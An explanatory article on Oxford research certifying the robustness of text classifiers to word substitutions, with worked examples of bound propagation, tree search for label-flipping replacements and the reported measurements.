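# Robustness certificates and guaranteed explanations for text classifiers and language models: the Oxford work

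## What is being certified, and who at Oxford worked on it?

A robustness certificate for a text classifier is a mathematical proof that the classifier assigns the same label to every text in a stated set, usually a set of small variations on a single original. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs instead of only testing them. From 2020, Marta Kwiatkowska, who leads a verification group at the University of Oxford, and her doctoral student Emanuele La Malfa extended it from image recognition to language. They found ways to compute such proofs for classifiers of film reviews and news stories, and then to explain a single decision with a proof attached. By 2022 they were arguing that the notion of robustness they had started with suits language poorly. Other researchers at Oxford have since taken up language models, the systems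 behind chatbots. These have no label to hold constant, so researchers must decide again what to prove.

### Texts as points

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed list of categories. In sentiment analysis the categories are typically "positive" and "negative"; in news classification they are topics such as sport or world affairs. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) worked with both kinds of classification in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*. One of their inputs was the film review "this is art paying homage to art", from a standard collection called the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Their network labelled the review positive.

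A neural network computes on numbers, so an embedding first maps each word of a vocabulary to a vector of real numbers. This example uses the GloVe embedding, which derives its vectors from counts of which words occur together in a large body of text. Each vector here has 50 entries. The review becomes a sequence of seven vectors, with the same vector for both occurrences of "art", and is padded to a fixed length of 25 words. The result is 25 × 50 = 1,250 numbers, or a single point in a space of 1,250 dimensions. The network turns this point into one score per category, and the category with the highest score is the label.

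For most points in that space, a small enough move leaves the same category with the highest score. The exceptions form the decision boundary, the surface where the two highest scores tie and the label changes. La Malfa and colleagues found that replacing "art" with "graffiti" moved the review across this boundary, so their network labelled it negative even though the replacement added no complaint.

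How far a change moves the text depends on the distance used, and two distances matter here. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. The L∞ distance is the largest absolute difference in any one coordinate. Suppose, with invented numbers and only three dimensions, that "art" is at (0.2, 0.5, 0.7) and "graffiti" is at (0.5, 0.1, 0.7). The differences are 0.3, −0.4 and 0, so replacing "art" with "graffiti" moves the text by √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 in L2 and by 0.4 in L∞. Unchanged words add nothing to either distance.

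The points within a given L2 distance of a text form a ball, and those within a given L∞ distance form a box. La Malfa and colleagues used L2 as a rough proxy for similarity of meaning, at least in embeddings that sort words by emotional polarity, and L∞ to compare the robustness of different models. A text's safe radius, in either distance, is its distance to the nearest point on the decision boundary.

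### What a proof adds to a test

Researchers usually judge a classifier by running it on texts it has not seen and counting how often it is right. The test set for IMDB, a collection of film reviews that the 2020 paper used, holds 25,000 reviews. The resulting accuracy is an estimate of performance on texts that resemble the sample, but it gives little information about how the classifier behaves in the neighbourhood of any one text.

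If each of the seven words in the earlier review about art has 10,000 candidate replacements, there are 70,000 ways to change one word, about 2.1 billion ways to change two, and 10²⁸ ways to change all seven. A computer can test all 70,000 single-word changes, and finding no failures would prove that the classifier is robust to them. Testing all 10²⁸ seven-word changes is infeasible, and a sample without failures doesn't rule out failures among the rest. If the set is a ball in the embedding space, it contains infinitely many points, so they can't all be tested individually.

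A certificate covers the whole set of inputs. In *When to Trust AI*, an overview of the field, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) describe the task as checking that the network's output satisfies a postcondition for every input that satisfies a precondition. In the review example, the precondition could be "the point lies within distance ε of the review" and the postcondition "the positive score is the highest". An attempt to verify this ends with a proof, a counterexample, or no conclusion.

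The postcondition requires the *same* label, which is weaker than requiring the correct one. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), the Oxford group of Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues explained that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, because the standard of correctness is what a person would see, which no one can write down as a formula. The same is true of whether a review is favourable. The verifier therefore checks a substitute condition, that the network gives one label throughout a region chosen so that a person would surely do the same.

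With this substitute, a certificate can supplement a measurement of accuracy but can't replace one. If the network mislabels the original text, a certificate proves that it mislabels everything nearby as well, and a program that always prints "positive" would pass every check of this kind.

### Soundness, completeness and the cost of exactness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verification method as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Certificates from an unsound method are useless, while an incomplete method is merely frustrating, since it sometimes returns "unknown" for a text that is robust.

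Having both can take a lot of computation. Many networks consist largely of ReLU nodes, which pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we fix which nodes are on and which are off, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to check. But a network with *n* such nodes has up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system that had only 300 of these nodes each, which allows about 10⁹⁰ patterns. They still proved several properties of those networks, because their search could ignore many of the nodes. But they concluded that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete in general, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A computer can check whether a proposed point flips the label by running the network once,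 but finding such a point may take an enormous search.

One gap in their proof was that a counterexample made of real numbers might need too many digits to be checked quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, closed this gap by checking the on/off pattern instead of the input. They then showed that the problem remains hard even for networks with just one layer.

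Computing a safe radius exactly is NP-hard too, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance of such a problem. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open at the start of December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists. The aircraft networks show that practical cases can be easier than the worst case, but large networks are still hard to verify. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verification becomes a struggle at a few million neurons.

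Practical methods therefore give up completeness but stay sound by computing bounds. Kwiatkowska and Zhang illustrate what is lost with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and a node in the next layer computes z₃ = max(0, z₁ + 3z₂). The problem is to find the largest possible value of z₃.

z₁ and z₂ can each reach 2, so z₃ cannot exceed 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. This bound is correct but loose, because z₁ reaches 2 only when both inputs equal 1, and z₂ is then 0. The true maximum is 6, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Kwiatkowska and Zhang get a tighter bound of 7 by tracking how z₁ and z₂ depend on the inputs. Both calculations are sound but incomplete. For example, z₃ always stays below 6.5, but a verifier using either bound would have to return "unknown" for that statement.

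Proving that no point within some distance of an input changes the label gives a lower bound on the safe radius, and the distance to any point with a different label gives an upper bound. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the example of a photograph of a "keep right" traffic sign. The proven lower bound is an L2 distance of 1.463, and the nearest misclassified image that the search found is at a distance of about 3. The true radius is between the two, and more computing time would narrow the gap.

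### From pictures to words

The safe radius comes from the group's work on images. Huang and colleagues assumed a region around each image small enough that a person could not tell the images in it apart, and required them all to have the same label. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how far such a region can extend before it includes a misclassified image. In one of their examples, a change of 0.88 in L2 distance changes the classification from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight".

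This is harder for text than for images. If every pixel value in a picture changes slightly, the result is still a picture and looks the same. But a slight change to the vector for "art" almost always produces a vector that corresponds to no word, and the closest real word may mean something else.

### The people and the papers

La Malfa wrote the first paper on text, in 2020, with Min Wu, who had co-written both image papers just described. The other co-authors were Luca Laurenti, Benjie Wang and Kwiatkowska at Oxford, and Anthony Hartshorn of the London company Genie AI. The work was partly funded by FUN2MODEL, a five-year project led by Kwiatkowska that started in October 2019 with £2.4 million from the European Research Council, according to the University of Oxford's *Projects* page. Text was one of the project's many applications. Its objectives, listed in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting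 for period 3*, range from guarantees of safety and fairness for machine-learned decisions to games between autonomous agents.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska wrote the 2021 paper on guaranteed explanations with Agnieszka Zbrzezny, Rhiannon Michelmore and Nicola Paoletti, according to the University of Oxford's *Emanuele La Malfa* page. In *The King Is Naked* (2022), La Malfa and Kwiatkowska objected that the notion of robustness inherited from images covers only a narrow range of what happens in language, and proposed a "semantic" notion instead. They also wrote *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (2022) with Matthew Wicker.

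The two principal authors, Kwiatkowska and La Malfa, motivate the work differently. Kwiatkowska and Zhang start from high-stakes decisions, with misread traffic signs as the main example, and want provable guarantees where an avoidable failure would do harm. They recommend certification mainly for safety- or security-critical settings because it requires so much computation. They also concede that standard text classifiers are so brittle when words change that certifying them may be unworkable. La Malfa's doctoral thesis, *On robustness for natural language processing* (2023), supervised by Kwiatkowska, starts from what makes language difficult for machines, such as grasping the meaning of a sentence or tracking relations between distant words.

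By the time of the thesis, researchers in the field had turned to language models. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. The output is a whole passage, and two runs on the same prompt can differ.

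*Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2023) examines the problem of access to language models. Some of the most powerful models are proprietary, and outsiders can use them only through a website or a programming interface. The proofs described so far are calculated from a network's internal weights, which these users do not have. La Malfa wrote the paper with Michael Wooldridge, Nigel Shadbolt and six others from Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Leeds. Kwiatkowska is not among the authors.

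The 2025 Oxford work on generated text comes from yet another group, Philip Torr's. Its certificates limit, for every possible prompt, the probability that a model produces any given response from a forbidden set. They drop the requirement that the answer stay the same.

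## How is the safe radius of a text computed?

La Malfa and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound on the safe radius, because finding its exact value would take too much computation. They prove the lower bound and find the upper bound by searching for replacement words that change the label.

### The radius for a chosen set of words

The definition begins with a choice of which words may change. Let I be the set of their positions. In "this is art paying homage to art", I = {3} lets only the first "art" vary, while I = {3, 7} lets both occurrences vary, independently of each other. For a text x and a distance ε, the ball around x contains every point that matches x exactly at the positions outside I and lies within ε of x at the positions in I:

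Ball(x, ε) = {x′ : ‖x′_I − x_I‖ ≤ ε, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i outside I}

The double bars stand for either the L2 or the L∞ distance. The maximal safe radius is the largest ε for which the network gives every point in the ball the same label as x.

A text therefore has a different safe radius for each choice of I. Adding a position to I can shrink the radius but never enlarge it, because the new ball contains the old one. We also can't work out the radius for a pair of words from the radii of the two words alone. Suppose the winning category leads by 0.4, and moving either of two words by a distance d can cut the lead by d. Each word alone has a safe radius of 0.4. If both can move, moving each by 0.2 is enough to remove the lead, so the pair has an L∞ radius of 0.2.

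A raw radius is hard to interpret unless you know how far apart the words are. In the 50-dimensional GloVe embedding, the two most distant words are 10.9 apart in L2. In a 50-dimensional embedding that the Keras library trains together with the classifier, they are only 0.66 apart. A radius of 0.5 would be small in GloVe but span most of the Keras vocabulary. La Malfa and colleagues therefore rescale every embedding before training so that each coordinate runs from 0 to 1.

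They then divide the radius by the diameter of the space, which they define as the distance from the text to the farthest point it could reach if the words in I changed. In their tables, they instead use the cube's full diagonal, which is at least as long. For one word in *d* dimensions, the diagonal is √*d* in L2, or about 2.24 for 5 dimensions and 7.07 for 50. In L∞ it is always 1, which makes L∞ convenient for comparing embeddings of different sizes.

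If the normalised radius is above 1, the ball contains the whole cube, and therefore every word in the vocabulary. Substituting other words for those in I then cannot change the label, even if the result is ungrammatical. A certified radius can exceed the diameter because the proofs described below also work for boxes that extend beyond the cube.

### A classifier small enough to solve by hand

Consider a classifier with a two-dimensional embedding and a text in which only one word can change. That word has the vector (0.6, 0.4). The classifier's margin, which is the score of the current label minus the score of the other label, is

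m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.4

The label stays the same as long as the margin m is positive. We can think of the constant 0.4 as the contribution of the words that do not change. At (0.6, 0.4), the coordinates sum to 1 and differ by 0.2, so the margin is 1 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4. The safe radius in L∞ is the size of the smallest box around (0.6, 0.4) in which the margin reaches zero.

This network is small enough to solve exactly. For any ε below 0.5, the sum x₁ + x₂ stays positive, so the first ReLU passes it on unchanged. That leaves two cases for the second ReLU:

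- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU passes on the difference, and the margin simplifies to 2x₂ − 0.4. It reaches zero at x₂ = 0.2, which is 0.2 below the starting value.
- If x₁ < x₂, the second ReLU returns zero, and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.4. In a box of radius ε the sum is at least 1 − 2ε, so the margin cannot reach zero until ε is 0.3.

The true radius is the smaller of these distances, 0.2, and (0.6, 0.2) is one of the nearest boundary points. Larger networks have too many cases to check this way, so they require a method that takes less computation.

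### Pushing intervals through the network

Interval propagation is the simplest such method. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate of the input and computes limits for every node in the next layer, then the layer after that, up to the output. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre μ and half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

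new centre = Wμ + b, new half-width = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, it is enough to apply the function to both ends of the interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example, x₁ lies between 0.6 − ε and 0.6 + ε, and x₂ between 0.4 − ε and 0.4 + ε. Their sum lies between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε, and their difference between 0.2 − 2ε and 0.2 + 2ε. The worst case for the margin combines the smallest sum with the largest difference:

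m ≥ (1 − 2ε) − (0.2 + 2ε) − 0.4 = 0.4 − 4ε

This limit reaches zero at ε = 0.1, so interval propagation certifies a radius of 0.1, half the true one.

The other half is lost because the calculation combines extremes that cannot occur together, as in the toy network of Kwiatkowska and Zhang. Here the sum is smallest when x₁ is as low as possible, while the difference is largest when x₁ is as high as possible. This can happen at every layer of a deep network, and Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting bounds are often loose for arbitrary networks. They got useful bounds by training networks to keep the intervals narrow. La Malfa and colleagues wanted to measure classifiers that had not been trained this way, so they used a tighter method.

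### Enclosing each activation between two lines

Linear relaxation tracks how each node depends on the input. Linear layers are easy to handle because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. The activation functions applied between layers, such as ReLU, are non-linear, so linear relaxation bounds each one above and below with straight lines that hold over the range of values its input can take.

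Suppose the input to a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the ReLU returns its input, and if u is at most zero, it returns zero. In both cases it is already a straight line. If l is negative and u is positive, the tightest upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) and has a slope of u/(u − l). Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain that any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 can serve as the lower line.

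Take ε = 0.15 in the example. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.3, so the first ReLU needs no approximation. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 0.5. The upper line for the second ReLU therefore joins (−0.1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and its value is 5/6 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). The margin subtracts this ReLU, so replacing it with its upper line can only make the margin smaller:

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 5/6 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) − 0.4 = (1/6)x₁ + (11/6)x₂ − 29/60

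Both coefficients are positive, so this expression is smallest when both coordinates are as low as possible, at (0.45, 0.25). Its value there is 0.05, which is above zero, so the label is safe throughout the box. For the same box, interval propagation gives a lower limit of −0.2, which is too low to prove that the label is safe.

The same steps work for any ε between 0.1 and 0.5. The upper line has a slope of (0.2 + 2ε)/4ε. At the corner where both coordinates are lowest, the difference is still 0.2, and the line has the value 0.1 + ε. The limit on the margin is therefore

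m ≥ (1 − 2ε) − (0.1 + ε) − 0.4 = 0.5 − 3ε

This reaches zero at ε = 1/6, so linear relaxation certifies a radius of about 0.167. The table compares both limits with the true minimum.

| Radius ε | Limit from interval propagation | Limit from linear relaxation | True smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0 |

The remaining error comes from the gap between the ReLU and its upper line. At ε = 0.15, in the corner just described, the ReLU gives 0.2 and the line gives 0.25. That gap accounts for the whole difference between the true margin of 0.10 and the proven limit of 0.05.

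We can remove the error by splitting the problem into two cases, x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂. Both ReLUs are linear in each case, so we recover the true radius of 0.2. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a family of methods called branch and bound that split a problem and compute bounds for each part. Splitting tightens the bounds, but the number of parts can grow quickly. The tools that La Malfa and colleagues adapted, CNN-Cert and POPQORN, do not split. They date from 2018 and 2019, and verification tools have continued to develop since. Eight teams entered an annual contest for such tools in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

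### CNN-Cert and POPQORN

Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *CNN-Cert*, apply linear relaxation to convolutional networks. When such a network classifies text, it applies the same small set of weights to one window of neighbouring words after another. To certify a radius, CNN-Cert proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a trial radius ε and computes the range of inputs that each activation function can receive.
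2. It encloses each activation function between two lines that are valid over that range.
3. Starting from an output score, it substitutes these lines backwards through the layers. Where a weight is positive, the upper limit uses the upper line, and where a weight is negative, it uses the lower line. The result is a pair of linear functions of the input, one always below the score and one always above it.
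4. It finds the lowest value of the lower function and the highest value of the upper one within the ball.
5. If the lowest possible score for the current label is above the highest possible score for the rival label, it tries a larger ε. Otherwise it tries a smaller one.

Step 4 needs no search. If the lower function is A·x + B, its smallest value in a ball around x₀ is

A·x₀ + B − ε‖A‖_q

For an L∞ ball, ‖A‖_q is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For an L2 ball, it is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the worked example at ε = 0.15, the coefficients 1/6 and 11/6 add up to 2, and the linear function equals 0.35 at the original word. Its smallest value is therefore 0.35 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.05, as before.

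Step 5 requires trial and error because a larger ε widens the range at every activation function, which changes the lines and therefore the coefficients. The comparison in step 5 also loses some precision, because the point that minimises one score may not be the point that maximises the other. Gowal and colleagues reduce this imprecision by bounding the difference between the two scores directly, as in the worked example.

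*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to recurrent networks, including the LSTM (long short-term memory) networks that La Malfa and colleagues also tested. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time and updates an internal state after each word. It controls the updates with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other quantities. For example, one gate sets how much of the old state to keep, and another sets how much new information to add.

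These products are harder to enclose than a single activation function, because both factors vary. Ko and colleagues therefore use planes instead of lines. For a gate σ(v) multiplied by a quantity z, a numerical optimiser chooses an upper and a lower plane of the form αv + βz + γ that enclose the product over the whole range of v and z. The rest of the method resembles CNN-Cert, substituting backwards from the last step to the first. On a server with 16 graphics processors, certifying 1,000 inputs took about four hours for LSTMs with four steps and a day for LSTMs with 14.

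La Malfa and colleagues also had to keep the words outside I fixed, so they give the coordinates of those words intervals of zero width. In the formula for step 4, the fixed words contribute only to the constant part, and ‖A‖_q covers only the coefficients of the words in I. If one word of the review about art can change, only 50 of the review's 1,250 numbers vary, which tends to keep the ranges inside the network narrower than if every word could change.

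Ko and colleagues had already computed radii for single words in a classifier that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. In a question about a location, "mountain" was among the three words with the smallest certified radii. They suggest that such radii could help show which words matter most. This is plausible, but a small certified radius can also mean that the bounds are loose at that position.

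### Searching for words that change the label

Any substitution that changes the label gives an upper bound on the safe radius. The difficulty is finding one close to the original text. Replacing several words at once allows too many combinations to try them all, so La Malfa and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples combinations at random and concentrates on those that look most promising.

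The root of the tree is the original text. Each vertex on the first level stands for changing the word at one position, and each vertex below it adds another position. In the review about art, one branch could lead from "change word 3" to "change words 3 and 7". A vertex fixes only the positions, and the search draws the replacement words at random. It repeats four steps:

1. **Select.** It picks the vertex at the edge of the tree with the highest value of Q/N + α√(2 ln N′/N). Here N is the number of visits to the vertex, N′ is the number of visits to its parent, and Q measures how far replacements there have lowered the network's confidence in the original label. The constant α is 0.5.
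2. **Expand.** It adds a child for each position that the branch has not yet used.
3. **Simulate.** For each child, it draws 1,000 sets of replacement words and runs the network on each resulting text. It saves every text that gets a different label.
4. **Backpropagate.** It updates the statistics of the vertex and of every vertex above it, up to the root.

The formula in the first step favours children with high average scores and children with few visits. Suppose that the parent has had 100 visits. One child has had 50 visits and an average score of 0.20, and another has had 5 visits and an average score of 0.10. The formula gives them values of about 0.41 and 0.78, so the search picks the second child, whose few visits outweigh its lower average score.

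In the simulation step, La Malfa and colleagues use the largest drop in confidence among the 1,000 draws as the score. They found the average to be a poor guide, because one effective replacement among many useless ones hardly changes it.

The replacement words come from a list of the original word's nearest neighbours in L2 distance, limited to 1,000 or 10,000 words depending on the experiment. The search can draw from this list uniformly or give closer words a higher probability. With three candidates at distances 1, 2 and 3, the weighted version would pick them with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. But with 1,000 candidates, no word has a probability above 1/999, so the draw is almost uniform. In practice, replacements stay close mainly because the length of the list is limited.

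A filter then removes replacements that do not fit the grammar of the sentence. It uses the Natural Language Toolkit, a software library, to label each word's part of speech in context. The filter keeps replacements that have the same part of speech as the original word, and some that have a different one but leave the sentence grammatical. For example, an adjective can sometimes replace a noun. An optional stricter filter keeps only synonyms and antonyms.

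This filter makes the successful substitutions more realistic, but it can also loosen the upper bound. The safe radius takes into account every point in the embedding space, so the distance to any word that changes the label is a valid upper bound, even if the word is ungrammatical. If the filter discards such a word and keeps one farther away, the reported bound is larger than necessary.

In the worked example, suppose the search finds a vocabulary word at (0.5, 0.1). Its coordinates sum to 0.6 and differ by 0.4, so the margin is 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.2, and the label changes. The coordinates have moved by 0.1 and 0.3, so the L∞ distance is 0.3, which is an upper bound on the safe radius.

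If the candidate lists allow a substitution that changes the label, the search is guaranteed to find one only as the number of simulations grows without limit. A search that stops early without finding one therefore doesn't prove that none exists. When the search finds none for a word, La Malfa and colleagues use the diameter of the embedding as that word's upper bound in their averages. This is a convention and not a proven bound, because the true radius is larger than the diameter if no point in the cube changes the label.

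### What the four numbers mean

The worked example gives four radii: 0.1 from interval propagation, 1/6 from linear relaxation, 0.2 as the exact value and 0.3 from the search.

The first two numbers are guarantees of the same kind. Any word, tested or not, whose coordinates all lie within 0.1 of the original's keeps the label, and linear relaxation extends this to 1/6. Words farther away may also keep the label. For instance, a word at (0.6, 0.21) is 0.19 away and keeps the label with a margin of 0.02, although neither method can certify a box that large.

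The exact radius of 0.2 means that every closer point keeps the label and that some points only slightly farther away lose it. Other points beyond 0.2 still keep the label. For example, (0.35, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.15) are both 0.25 away, but the first keeps the label with a margin of 0.35, while the second changes it with a margin of −0.1. We also can't tell from the exact radius whether any word lies just outside the box, since most points in the space correspond to no word.

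The upper bound of 0.3 means that a real word at that distance changes the label, so no correct method can certify a radius of 0.3 or more. Closer words may also change the label, and other words at the same distance may leave it unchanged.

### Why both bounds are needed

We can't tell from the lower bound alone whether the classifier is fragile or the proof is loose. A certified radius of 1/6 is compatible with a true radius of 0.17 or of 5. The upper bound doesn't guarantee robustness, because even a thorough search can miss a counterexample. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, a standard attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts found no perturbation of size up to 0.1 that changed the network's label for an image of a handwritten eight. An exhaustive search then found an image within the same limit that the network classified as a two.

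Estimates without a proof can also be wrong. Boopathy and colleagues compared their bounds with CLEVER, a method that estimates the safe radius without guaranteeing it. On one image classifier, CLEVER's average estimate in L2 was 0.70, while attacks had found misclassified images at an average distance of 0.29. The estimate must therefore have been larger than the true radius for at least some images.

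The certified lower bound and the upper bound found by attack can be far apart. On a network with two layers and 20 nodes, small enough to solve exactly, Boopathy and colleagues certified an average L∞ radius of 0.0371, less than half the exact average of 0.0830. The best attack reached 0.0871, within 5% of the exact value. On LeNet, a larger network, the certified radius was 0.0120 and the attack distance was 0.1705, about 14 times as large. Nobody computed the exact radius for LeNet, though the result on the small network suggests it might also be close to the attack distance.

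The gap between the certified radius and the attack distance also grows with the length of the input. Ko and colleagues fed images of handwritten digits to LSTMs as a sequence of slices and let every slice vary at once. The average attack distance was about 13 times the certified L∞ radius with four slices and about 32 times with 14. La Malfa and colleagues fix most of the words, so fewer inputs vary, but a change to an early word still passes through every later step of the network.

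For text, the gap has a further cause that more computing power would not remove. The two bounds that La Malfa and colleagues compute cover different sets of points. The lower bound applies to every point in the embedding space, while the search for the upper bound considers only real words. If (0.5, 0.1) is the closest word that changes the label in the worked example, the upper bound will stay at 0.3 however long the search runs. Even a perfect proof could not raise the lower bound above 0.2. In the earlier work on images, Wu and colleagues designed their two bounds to converge. They searched a fine grid of possible images for both bounds, and covered the points in between by using a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. La Malfa and colleagues do not use such a limit.

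If the bounds are far apart, we can't tell whether all the texts at a distance between them keep the label, although we can still run the network on any one of them to check its label. Wide gaps also make classifiers hard to compare. If one classifier has bounds of 0.01 and 0.9 and another has bounds of 0.02 and 0.8, either could have the larger safe radius.

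## What did the safe-radius measurements find?

La Malfa and colleagues trained more than 20 classifiers and measured their robustness on 100 texts from each of four datasets. With 50-dimensional embeddings, the radius they could certify for a single word was usually below 1% of the diameter of the embedding space. Yet for most words, their search found no replacement that changed the label.

### The classifiers and their texts

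The convolutional networks had three layers, and the LSTMs had 256 hidden nodes for each gate. La Malfa and colleagues kept both designs plain because they wanted to measure ordinary models.

Two of the datasets, IMDB and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), contain positive and negative film reviews. The other two contain news items, grouped into four topics in AG News and seven in NEWS. The networks' input was limited to 100 words for IMDB, 49 for AG News, 25 for SST and 14 for NEWS. IMDB reviews average 231 words, so less than half of a typical review fit within the limit.

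The Keras embedding, trained with the classifier, mostly captures whether a word is positive or negative. GloVe and GloVeTwitter, a version built from tweets, are pre-trained. Depending on the embedding, the classifiers correctly labelled 74% to 83% of the film reviews and 41% to 90% of the news texts.

### How far apart are the bounds?

The table shows the results for replacing one word at a time, with 50-dimensional embeddings. A "flip" is a replacement that changes the label. All radii and bounds are average L2 distances divided by the diameter.

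| Dataset and embedding | Certified radius | Texts with a flip | Words with a flip | Upper bound, all words | Upper bound, words with a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Keras | 0.055 | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.986 | 0.058 |
| IMDB, GloVe | 0.018 | 39.7% | 5.1% | 0.951 | 0.055 |
| AG News, Keras | 0.002 | 50.0% | 15.6% | 0.852 | 0.056 |
| AG News, GloVe | 0.005 | 22.4% | 10.8% | 0.898 | 0.062 |
| SST, Keras | 0.004 | 52.2% | 19.9% | 0.813 | 0.063 |
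| SST, GloVe | 0.007 | 81.1% | 37.4% | 0.646 | 0.054 |
| NEWS, GloVe | 0.001 | 96.5% | 34.0% | 0.679 | 0.057 |

The first percentage is the share of texts in which the search found at least one flip. The second is the approximate chance that a randomly chosen word has a flip. These definitions come from a caption in the paper's appendix. A caption in the main text is worded differently, but only the appendix's version fits the reported upper bounds.

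For IMDB with GloVe, the lower bound was 0.018 and the upper bound was 0.951, a range that seems too wide to reveal much about the true radius. The upper bound is near 1 mainly because the search usually failed. It found a flip for only 5.1% of the words, at an average distance of 0.055, and La Malfa and colleagues counted the other 94.9% at the full diameter of 1. The average is therefore about 0.051 × 0.055 + 0.949 × 1 = 0.952, which matches the reported value apart from rounding.

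On IMDB with GloVe, the average upper bound for words with a flip is only about three times the average certified radius. On NEWS, it is about 30 times. These ratios are rough because the certified average covers all the words, while the upper-bound average covers only those with a flip.

The last column hardly varies, while the certified radii differ by a factor of about 30 before rounding. This is probably because the search only tries a word's nearest neighbours, so the distance to a successful replacement depends largely on how far away the farthest neighbour on the list is.

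### What the flips look like

The number of words whose replacement could change the label varied widely across three AG News stories. The network assigned a story about Dell leaving part of the Chinese computer market to science and technology with a confidence of 0.53, and the search found replacements that changed this label for 47 of the story's 48 words. Replacing "china" with "u.s." or "exits" with "misses" changed it to world news. For a story about a Dutch retailer, classified with a confidence of 0.86, the search found no such replacements among 42 words. For a sports story with a confidence of 0.75, it found them for three of 33 words, including "wrestling" for "champ.". Lower confidence seems to go with fragility here, but three stories are too few to establish a pattern.

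Some flips are clearly mistakes, since a story about Dell leaving the American computer market would still be about technology. Replacing two words can also cause mistakes. The network correctly labelled "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre" as negative, but labelled "it's not gratifying just decently mediocre" as positive.

Allowing more replacements makes flips easier to find. On SST with GloVe, the share of texts with a flip rose from 81.1% with one replacement to 97.6% with four. On IMDB with GloVe, it rose from 39.7% to 57.5%.

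### Larger embeddings have smaller certified radii

On SST, the normalised certified radius falls from 0.278 with 5-dimensional Keras vectors to 0.141 with 10 dimensions, 0.023 with 25, 0.004 with 50 and 0.002 with 100. Part of the fall comes from dividing by the diameter, which grows from 2.24 to 10. Without that division, the radius still shrinks by a factor of 27, from 0.623 to 0.023.

The larger embeddings also made the SST classifiers more accurate, from 75% with 5 dimensions to 82% with 100. On IMDB, accuracy stayed between 78% and 79% while the normalised radius fell from about 0.61 to 0.03, so the results don't show a consistent trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

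The search results give little support to La Malfa and colleagues' suggestion that inputs with more dimensions are inherently easier to attack, although they write that the search confirms the trend. They report search results for two sizes of the same embedding only on NEWS, where the larger size did slightly better. Going from 50 to 100 dimensions lowered the share of words with a flip from 34.0% to 29.1% with GloVe, and from 30.6% to 27.7% with GloVeTwitter. With two to four replacements, the larger size had the lower share in five of six comparisons. The radii may therefore shrink partly because the proofs are looser.

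### Texts that no single word can flip

For some IMDB reviews with small Keras embeddings, the certified radius at every position was larger than the diameter of the embedding, so no single-word replacement can change their labels.

The paper's strongest guarantee covers single-word replacements, but exhaustive testing could also provide it. The 10-dimensional Keras embedding has 88,587 words, so a 100-word review has only about 8.9 million single-word variants. Proofs would be more useful for two simultaneous replacements, which produce about 39 trillion variants.

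The certified radii are much smaller for several words than for one. On AG News with 50-dimensional GloVe, the L∞ radius was 0.040 for one word, 0.020 for two, 0.013 for three, 0.009 for four and 0.008 for five. Each value is close to 0.040 divided by the number of words, as expected if the effects of the changes add up. A guarantee against all replacements would require a radius of 1.

### Word position and text length

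On both news datasets, the LSTMs had smaller certified radii for the first words of a text than for later ones. The convolutional networks did not show this pattern. In the headline "arizona seeks to build its own mexico border fence", the LSTM's radius grows from 0.06 for "arizona" to 0.19 for "fence" and 0.26 for the padding that follows.

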